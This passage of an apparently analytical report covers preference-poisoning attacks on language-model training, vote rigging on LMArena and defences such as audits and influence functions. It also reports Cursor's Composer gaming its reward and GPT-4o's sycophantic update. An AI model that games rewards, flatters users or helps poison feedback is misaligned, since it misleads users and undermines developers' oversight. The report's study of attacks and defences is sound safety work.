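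This conclusion understates the benefit of the real images. A generator that produced only horses, ships and trucks in equal numbers would have an average reward of 2, compared with 5.5 for one that produced all classes equally. Bringing the model back towards equal classes therefore repairs much of the damage, though it doesn't give users the airplanes they want. In a later paper, Wei and colleagues summarise the 2025 result more mildly, saying that real data improves robustness.

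The theoretical result on real data is less informative than the experiment. In terms of the curated share η, it puts the long-run average of exp(r) at or above

reference average + φ / (1 − η) × lowest covariance in any round.

When the covariance is negative, this lower bound is below the reference average, but that doesn't show that the reward will fall that far, or at all. The formula also leaves out the division by the average of exp(s), so adding 10 to every dishonest reward would multiply the covariance by about 22,000 without changing anyone's choices. If the covariance is positive, the lower bound could then exceed the highest reward of any output.

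The next table uses the update formula to estimate how much protection to expect. It shows the final share of the better type at large K when the reference data is split equally between the two types and the reward ratio is 4. The last column assumes that flipped labels have exactly reversed the reward model's preference.

| Curated share η | Honest picks | 30% dishonest picks | Reversed reward model |
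|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 59% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 74% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 0% |

With a reversed reward model, adding reference data at η = 0.5 lets the better type keep 30 per cent of outputs instead of disappearing. With direct picks, the same reference data lowers the better type's share from 83 per cent to 59 per cent, because honest users still make most of the picks and reference data weakens their influence as well as the attackers'. A developer who uses a reward model to select outputs therefore has a stronger reason to keep η low than one who trains directly on users' picks.

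## How many corrupted labels it takes in language-model training

Wei and Zhang flipped 20 per cent of the labels in their attacks on image generators, but a much smaller share can be enough in language-model training. The share needed depends mainly on the attacker's goal. Making all of a model's outputs worse requires overriding much of what honest users have expressed, while promoting one answer or false claim involves only the few comparisons that concern it.

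### Promoting or demoting one answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the answers. In their language experiment, they trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on 30,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer was less harmful. They tried to promote the answer that a model trained on unaltered labels scored lowest, and to demote the one it scored highest. They measured success by how often the promoted answer then outscored other answers, and how often the demoted answer scored below them. Flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels, about 90, gave a success rate of nearly 100 per cent for both goals, although they ran this experiment only once.

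The attack needed so few flips because the dataset contains many identical or very similar answers. To promote an answer, the attacker needs to flip only the comparisons that the answer or a near-copy lost. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed because almost all the other labels were unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also used corrupted reward models to train a language model with RLHF. They chose a target answer at random. The model gave that answer less than 1 per cent of the time without an attack, 93 per cent of the time when they flipped 1 per cent of the labels, and 99 per cent when they flipped 5 per cent. The attack strongly controlled one answer, but this doesn't show that the model became more harmful in general.

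Other kinds of data were harder to corrupt. Flipping 1 per cent of the labels in a product-recommendation test gave a success rate of 60 to 70 per cent. In two of three simulated robot tasks, promotion succeeded only slightly more than half the time even with 10 per cent of labels flipped. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore reflects the safety dataset as much as it does reward models.

In the robot tasks, the attacker didn't need to know the reward model's design, and success fell only slowly as the attacker knew less of the data. Access to the right labels is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators labelled the larger collection their safety data came from, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6 per cent of it. But if the developer assigns comparisons at random, those four would judge only about 5 of any 90 comparisons that matter for a particular target.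 An attack that needs only 0.3 per cent of the labels can therefore require control of a much larger share of the annotators.

### Why the effect of a flip is easy to compute

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It relies on a property of RLHF: the best model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r(x)/β), up to a common factor. Rearranging this gives the reward that a model's probabilities imply:

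r(x) = β × log(new p(x) / starting p(x)) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, so training can adjust the language model's probabilities directly.

In log-linear DPO, every output has a fixed list of features, and its probability is proportional to e to the power of a weighted sum of those features. Training changes only the weights. Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and let P be the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice. The label then pulls the weights in the direction d with strength β × (1 − P). After a flip, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength β × P. The total change is

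β × (1 − P) + β × P = β

along d, whatever P is. If P is 0.75, for example, a pull of 0.25β becomes an opposite pull of 0.75β. If P is 0.9, a pull of 0.1β becomes an opposite pull of 0.9β.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property to analyse attacks on a dataset that is complete before training starts. Each flip has a fixed effect, so the effects of several flips can be added together without retraining the model. In an ordinary neural network, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip changes too.

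By the same arithmetic, targeted flips have a larger effect than random ones. A hundred flips that all push the weights in the same direction have 100 times the effect of one flip, while a hundred in unrelated directions have only about 10 times the effect, and probably not in the direction the attacker wants. Random flips do share the effect of weakening whatever preferences most labels have in common.

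### The smallest number of flips

Training ends when the pulls of all the labels cancel out, together with a term that keeps the weights near their starting values. At any other set of weights, the honest labels pull the model away. An attacker who wants a particular target model therefore needs flips that exactly offset this pull. If G is the size of the pull and no feature list is longer than 1, one flip can contribute at most 2β, so

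number of flips ≥ G / (2β).

Yang and colleagues also derive two certificates, which are conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. One depends on the largest combined effect that the dataset as a whole allows. The other depends on the largest effect of a single flip, B, and on the greatest similarity between the directions of any two flips, μ, which runs from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for directions along the same line. K flips (here K is a number of flips, not of outputs on a screen) can't reach the target exactly if

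G² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1)).

If G is 10 and B is 1, the attacker needs at least 10 flips when μ is 1, 28 when μ is 0.1, and 100 when μ is 0.

A single pair of near-identical comparisons brings μ close to 1, so this certificate gives little protection on datasets with many duplicates. Each certificate also covers only one target model, and other changes could still do harm. If the attacker would accept a model close to the target, the certificates limit the remaining pull on the weights but don't directly limit how the model behaves.

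The experiments on real preferences used small samples from Reddit discussions. Yang and colleagues flipped 7 of 50 labels, or 10 of 401, used the resulting labels to define the target, and then tested whether their methods could recover the flips. The methods often did, and the retrained models came close to the target. This confirms the geometry, but it doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a target chosen another way.

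Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how few labels an attacker could flip and still reproduce the effect of an existing attack. For a reward model with fixed features, the labels affect the result only through a weighted sum of feature differences. Many sets of flips can give the same sum, especially when there are far more labels than features, so the attacker can choose the smallest set. They derive lower and upper limits on this minimum number of flips. In tests on artificial data, the number of flips began to fall once there were about five times as many labels as features.

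They applied this method to an attack that makes a language model's answers longer, from Wang, Wu and colleagues' *RLHFPoison*. The original attack flipped 5 per cent of the labels.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |

The models were Phi-3.5-mini and two versions of Llama-2, with 3,072 to 5,120 features. The smallest dataset had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, so the number of corrupted labels could not be reduced.

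The attacks with fewer flips did not always have the same effect as the originals. On HH-RLHF, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55 per cent longer, but the version with 30 per cent fewer flips made them only 27 per cent longer. The theory assumes fixed features and an attacker who can adjust the probability of each label, whereas these experiments trained the whole model and allowed only label flips. Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the entire dataset, so the reduction in flips applies more to an insider than to an ordinary user.

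### Corrupting a whole topic

An attacker who controls the training software can change any label, so the main constraint is avoiding detection. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, studied a compromised training platform that finds comparisons about a chosen topic and flips their labels. In their example, a customer wants a model that produces less hate speech. The dataset had 6,192 comparisons, and a classifier found hate speech in a quarter of them. The researchers flipped 25 to 100 per cent of the labels in this group, or about 6 to 25 per cent of all labels.

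Flipping every label on the topic lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent, and that of another from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent. These drops are small enough that a developer who checked only overall accuracy might not suspect an attack. The researchers then used the corrupted reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, and the resulting text generally scored lower on an uncorrupted reward model. That reward model was right only about two times in three, and all the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much hate speech a modern model would produce.

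In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they edited 3 per cent of the preferred answers to mention a company or a political subject. The models' answers changed mainly after prompts with a particular phrase, so the success rates don't apply to ordinary votes, but they varied widely between models. Averaged over four subjects, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b.

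Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The attack also made some models less helpful. When a judge compared answers for helpfulness, it preferred the unattacked Qwen-1.5-14b's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers 58 per cent of the time. After the attack, that rate fell to between 26 and 51 per cent.

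Fu and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted data from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with the share. On the steepest fitted line, each additional percentage point multiplies mentions by about six, but a share of 0.1 per cent raises them by only about 20 per cent. The fitted lines therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model.

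### What one user's votes can do

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't edit them. The attacker has to get the model to produce a false or insecure answer some of the time, and then votes for it. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples that included 200 simulated votes of this kind. They mainly used KTO, a training method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons.

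One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model originally chose the false one 5 per cent of the time. After training, this rose to 51 or 65 per cent, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent result suggests that the model no longer favoured either statement, and only the 65 per cent result suggests that it had come to favour the false one. In a similar test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

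The false claims rarely appeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Using 2,000 malicious votes among 5,000 examples had no clear effect on its answers about the invented animal or the financial news. With 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000 examples, it repeated the false claim in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote. After 200 malicious votes, 60 per cent of the model's programs skipped a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned with a new claim.

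The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the model chose the false statement about the animal only about 11 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the original 5 per cent than to 51 or 65, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to the KTO result.

In the financial news test, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. This seems to conflict with the theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), which considers an attacker who adds new comparisons. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the number the attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset.

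The difference probably comes from the attackers' goals. An attacker who wants a model to match a complete target has to overcome every honest label that disagrees with it, and a larger dataset contains more of those labels. Ordinary votes on recipes or emails don't contradict a false headline, so adding more of them does little to protect the model. A user could plausibly cast 100 votes, but the test doesn't show whether 100 would still affect a model trained on millions.

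The table compares the main results. The shares are not directly comparable, because the goals and the attackers' access differ.

| Study | Model and data | Share corrupted | Who could do it | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model, 30,000 comparisons | 0.3% | Someone able to flip chosen labels throughout the dataset | Target outscores nearly all other answers, or almost none | Little change in accuracy |
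| Kusaka and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-2, up to 160,800 comparisons | 3.5–4.6% | An insider who knows all the data | Answers 27–127% longer | Main results cover length only |
| Yang and colleagues | Log-linear DPO, 50 or 401 comparisons | 14% or 2.5% | An insider who knows the data and features | Model comes close to a constructed target | Main results cover distance from target only |
| Entezami and Naseh | Small reward models and GPT-2, 6,192 comparisons | 6–25% | The operator of a training platform | Generally lower scores from an honest reward model | Reward-model accuracy falls by up to 7 points |
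| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5–32 billion parameters | 3% | Someone able to edit the dataset | 1 to 82 points more mentions | Some models become less helpful |
| Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, 2,000 examples | 10% | One ordinary user | False statement chosen 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Little change in general knowledge |

### From one training run to a loop

All the studies in the table corrupt a dataset once and then train on it, whereas a curation loop can amplify a small bias by selecting for it again in every round. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, come closest to testing this in a language model. They tried to make the model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. They added comparisons equal to 1 per cent of one dataset and 4.6 per cent of another. A reward model trained on the corrupted data then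 selected the best of 32 answers to each prompt in each of three rounds of retraining.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10 per cent of the selected answers. This happened in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases with a positive message, the mentions reached at least 95 per cent. Negative messages were harder to spread. The reward models stayed as accurate as before on the original comparisons.

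Best-of-32 selection can make a very rare type of answer common. If the reward model always selects that type when it is available and the generator learns the selected answers perfectly, a type that starts as 0.1 per cent of answers grows to 3 per cent after one round, 64 per cent after two and nearly 100 per cent after three. In practice, the reward model has to favour the planted answers strongly, because each one competes with 31 others. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred planted answers to good original ones at least 82.8 per cent of the time.

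The first generator had also trained on planted answers, so it already produced some of the intended mentions. An uncorrupted reward model selected few answers with these mentions until most of the generator's answers contained them. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't retrain the generator on those selections, so their results don't show whether doing so over several rounds would have eliminated the mentions.

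A corrupted reward model has the same errors whether a developer uses it once or many times, so the results for single training runs partly apply to a loop. But because those errors compound over the rounds, a share of corrupted labels that does little harm in one training run may not be safe in a loop.

The minimum numbers of flips and the certificates apply to a fixed dataset, so they don't carry over directly to a loop that collects new labels every round. In such a loop, the attacker has to keep corrupting new comparisons. Honest users can also reject the outputs that earlier flips promoted, though they are unlikely to do this for a subject they never ask about. But a target that can't be reached in one training run may be reachable over several, since each round can start from a model that the attacker has already changed.

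Baumgärtner and colleagues corrupted the labels once and kept the same reward model throughout, so honest users could not correct it. The image experiments used new labels every round, but with 20 per cent of them flipped. Neither set-up shows how small a share of corrupted labels could steer a language model that keeps learning from new feedback.

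## Feedback signals in deployed products

The attacks in the last section can affect a commercial model only if its developer trains on feedback from ordinary users. Several companies say they do, though most publish few details. The best-documented failure of such training so far came from honest ratings.

### Which services train on users' feedback

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

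In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training teaches the model to withhold a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. This method trains directly on rejected suggestions, which a curation loop would discard.

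The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

Cursor now trains Composer, its coding agent, on rewards derived from users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release an updated model every five hours, running a set of tests before each release. In an A/B test, which compared versions given to different users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

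The same post describes two cases of reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A failed task received a negative reward but a discarded one received none, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

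Cursor's speed is unusual. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements, and release new models every few months. Some also use feedback from the public. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements to help train reward models for GPT-4. Under the *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its developer site, Google uses ratings, written comments and votes between answers to develop its products and machine-learning technologies.

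| Service | Feedback | Stated use | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Reward for reinforcement learning | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Reward for reinforcement learning | As often as every 5 hours |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | One of several rewards | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year |
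| Google AI Studio | Ratings, comments and votes | Developing products and models | Not stated |

Many more companies train on the conversations themselves. King, Klyman and colleagues analysed the privacy policies of six leading US developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six feed users' inputs back into their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). The article also reports that Anthropic began doing so in September 2025 for users who didn't opt out. But a policy that allows training on conversations doesn't show whether a company also uses ratings as rewards.

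### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

After fine-tuning, OpenAI trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations.

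Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had probably amplified the problem. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Changes to training that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one under the main reward, and two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer's score. Either change alone leaves it 0.4 points behind, but both together put it 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to encourage flattery.

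OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these positive results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

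The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. If users reward flattery, that bias affects both the training and the test.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made the problem clear. That night, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

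OpenAI then promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, deception or unreliability, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try updates early. In its first account, it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

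No attacker was involved, so a filter for dishonest users would not have prevented the failure. The ratings probably reflected what people thought of an answer just after reading it, which can differ from how well it served them later. The update may even have counted as an improvement under the narrow definition of alignment used for curation loops, which is a high average reward from honest users. The update was a single round of reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence about how such an error would grow over many rounds.

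### Who gives feedback and what it measures

Only some of a product's users rate its outputs. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, mostly recruited through AI forums, social media and a paid survey site. Of these, 76 per cent had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63 per cent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 per cent had written comments.

More than three quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63 per cent were men. A similar share followed AI topics at least weekly, and 41 per cent had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to rate answers, but the association was weak.

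These figures can't show what share of all ChatGPT users give feedback. The researchers screened the paid respondents for people who had given it, and the other recruitment channels favoured AI enthusiasts. The survey also dates from ChatGPT's first six months, when only about one in six US adults had used it. The survey is better evidence of why people give feedback. Those who wrote comments mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT or report a technical problem. Apart from miscellaneous answers, social and ethical concerns were the least common motive.

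Some feedback applies only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots and used a language model to judge whether each one should apply to every user who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9 per cent should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its judgements. In one conversation, for example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should be vegan, a requirement that other users may not share.

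Seeing the relevant feedback helped models fix the problems users had raised. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 26 per cent of them when it revised its answers without the feedback and 53 per cent with it. The rate for the larger Gemini 3 Flash rose from 70 to 89 per cent. The measurements on real conversations are approximate, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated judge about whether a problem had been fixed.

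In a separate test, the researchers inserted errors into good answers and varied how much detail they gave in the feedback. Feedback that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, is the closest equivalent of a thumbs-down.

| Feedback on the inserted error | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Only that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
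| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A thumbs-down can therefore help, but it leaves out much of what the user knows. The models in this study revised individual answers without being retrained, so the gains from training on such feedback could differ.

Automated judges often did not detect the improvement. In real conversations where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision in 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller model's. A developer relying on such a judge could wrongly conclude that honest feedback is worthless.

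### Manipulating votes on comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates a Bradley-Terry score for each model from all the votes. A high ranking is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to manipulate it.

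Two research teams studied how many votes it would take to manipulate a leaderboard. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first trained simple classifiers to recognise a model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate for most models. Starting from about 1.7 million past votes, the researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

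| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to request so many comparisons because a particular model appears in only about 1.5 per cent of them. The researchers estimated that, with no defences in place, the main cost of the attack would be 440 dollars, for training the classifiers.

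*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method that uses every comparison. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote can affect a model's rank even when that model isn't in the comparison. To move a model past the one just above it, an attacker can also vote against that rival whenever it appears, or change the scores of models that both have faced. In simulations, a few hundred such votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one example, the method raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

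Rankings can also be fragile without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the order of the top models.

Both teams warned LMArena's operators in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of the data. The site already had some protection against bots and malicious users. By May 2025, it was also running an automated bot check on every chat and vote, limiting daily votes from each IP address, and delaying ranking updates so that staff could deal with problems.

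According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena strengthened its filters in July 2025 for repeated prompts, which removed about 10 per cent of votes, and for prompts asking a model to identify itself, which accounted for less than 4 per cent. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It described those votes as arbitrary, so the change doesn't show that anyone had attacked the site. From January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings.

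### Whether the votes influence training

Votes on Arena can also reach developers' training data. On its *How It Works* page, Arena tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models for the same purpose. Under the 2025 policy, developers could receive samples of up to 20 per cent of the votes from such tests. Arena doesn't specify how each developer uses the data, so it is unclear how many use the votes as preference labels in training.

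Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI and Google together received over 39 per cent of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In their experiment, a model trained on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data scored 112 per cent higher than its baseline on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar prompts. Arena data includes prompts and answers as well as votes, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the votes.

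Votes can influence a model even if its developer never trains on them. A company can test several unreleased versions and publish the one that voters like best, which applies best-of-n selection to whole models. Singh and colleagues estimate that testing ten versions can raise a company's score by about 100 points, and a 100-point lead on LMArena's scale corresponds to winning 64 per cent of comparisons. LMArena disputed some of their claims but promised improvements. It now marks the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

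A developer can also train a version of its model to please voters. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then changed its rules. Manipulated votes could therefore affect a company's training data, what it aims for in training, or which version it releases.

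### Whether outsiders have degraded a commercial model

There is no publicly documented case of outsiders making a commercial model worse through ratings, picks or preference labels. OpenAI traced both GPT-4o's sycophancy and its later models' tendency to mention goblins to its own training choices. Cursor found flaws in its own rewards. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate their ranking. An anonymous internet user has claimed to have rigged the ranking to win bets, but the operators disputed the claim, which did not concern a model's training.

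This absence of reports is stronger evidence against a successful attack if such attacks usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack has succeeded. If 90 per cent of successful attacks would become public, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If 10 per cent would, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

Users would probably notice an attack that made a popular model much worse, as they noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. Outsiders might still not learn the cause, since only the company has the training data and the records of who gave each rating. It may also have commercial or security reasons not to publish what it finds.

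A smaller change could go unnoticed for much longer. The goblin habit lasted through several releases before OpenAI found its cause, even though it was visible in the answers. A slight bias towards one company's products would be harder to spot, because a user who sees one recommendation can't tell whether the model makes it unusually often. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against large, obvious attacks on major products, but weak evidence against small, targeted ones.

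## Detecting and limiting manipulated feedback

Users may never notice a small, targeted attack, so a developer who trains on their choices has to look for one. Some measures restrict who can give feedback, while others remove suspect labels, make training less sensitive to them, or test the retrained model before release.

### Who may give feedback

A developer can make fake feedback more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* models the attacker's cost as

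accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation.

Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and limiting the actions per account forces an attacker to use more accounts. If an account costs 1 dollar and allows 50 actions, an attack with 45,000 actions needs 900 accounts and costs 900 dollars. A CAPTCHA, a test that is hard for bots, raises the price of each action.

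Such limits do little against small attacks. In one of Hillel and colleagues' tests, 100 malicious votes were enough to promote a false headline, and only two accounts would be needed to cast them. Strict limits also affect honest users. One of the paper's suggestions is to set the limit at the median level of normal use, which would restrict the more active half of them. Requiring a login may also change how people use the service, because they would no longer be anonymous.

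Developers can also tie paid annotators' earnings to the quality of their work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes mixing in questions with known answers, which gives annotators a reason to be careful throughout. Preference labels are harder to check this way because honest people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that checking annotators against experts can take many samples, and recommends measuring how consistent each annotator's own answers are. This can expose carelessness, but it can miss a saboteur who reverses every choice, because the reversed answers are still consistent with each other.

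### Auditing labels against a trusted panel

In an audit, a panel of trusted people judges a sample of the labelled pairs again, and the developer measures how often the panel agrees with the labels. Suppose honest labels agree with the panel 75 per cent of the time. If someone flips a fraction f of labels at random, agreement becomes

0.75 × (1 − f) + 0.25 × f = 0.75 − 0.5f.

Agreement falls by only half of f because some flips turn a disagreement into an agreement. The table shows how many pairs the panel must judge to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

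| Labels flipped | Agreement | Pairs to re-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 156 |
| 10% | 70% | 610 |
| 5% | 72.5% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 74% | 15,000 |
| 0.3% | 74.85% | 655,000 |

Detecting a fall in agreement half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A panel can therefore detect a large random attack in a day or two, but a fall small enough to require 15,000 pairs would take 500 hours to detect at two minutes per pair.

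These figures assume that the developer knows the honest rate exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from an equally large sample of trusted labels, detecting a 20 per cent flip rate takes about 330 pairs in each sample. The honest rate can also change without any attack. For example, agreement might fall to 74 per cent if newer answers are harder to compare.

Random sampling is almost useless for detecting targeted flips. Wu and colleagues needed to flip only about 90 of 30,000 labels to promote one answer. A random sample of 156 pairs would contain about 0.5 flipped labels on average. The 655,000 pairs in the last row are more than 20 times as many as the dataset contains.

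An attacker who can flip only a few labels will choose those with the most effect, so the panel should also check the most influential pairs. If the 200 most influential pairs contained 45 of the 90 flips, agreement on those pairs would fall to about 64 per cent, and judging about 124 of them would be enough to detect the fall. Honest mistakes can also be influential, so the panel should compare this agreement rate with the rate for influential labels from trusted annotators.

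### Tracing which labels matter

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. The developer collects a small set of trusted comparisons and calculates, for each training label,

influence = −(gradient of the loss on the trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the label).

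A gradient lists how a loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model perform worse on the trusted comparisons, so the label is suspect.

The exact calculation takes too much computation for a large model, so the researchers approximate H and compress each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11 hours and scoring took 92 seconds, compared with 29 hours for an earlier method.

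One test of the method used a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and 15,000 comparisons, with 6.56 per cent of the labels flipped to favour longer answers. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80 per cent of the time. For flips that favoured flattery, the figure was 71 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for other scoring methods and 50 per cent for guessing.

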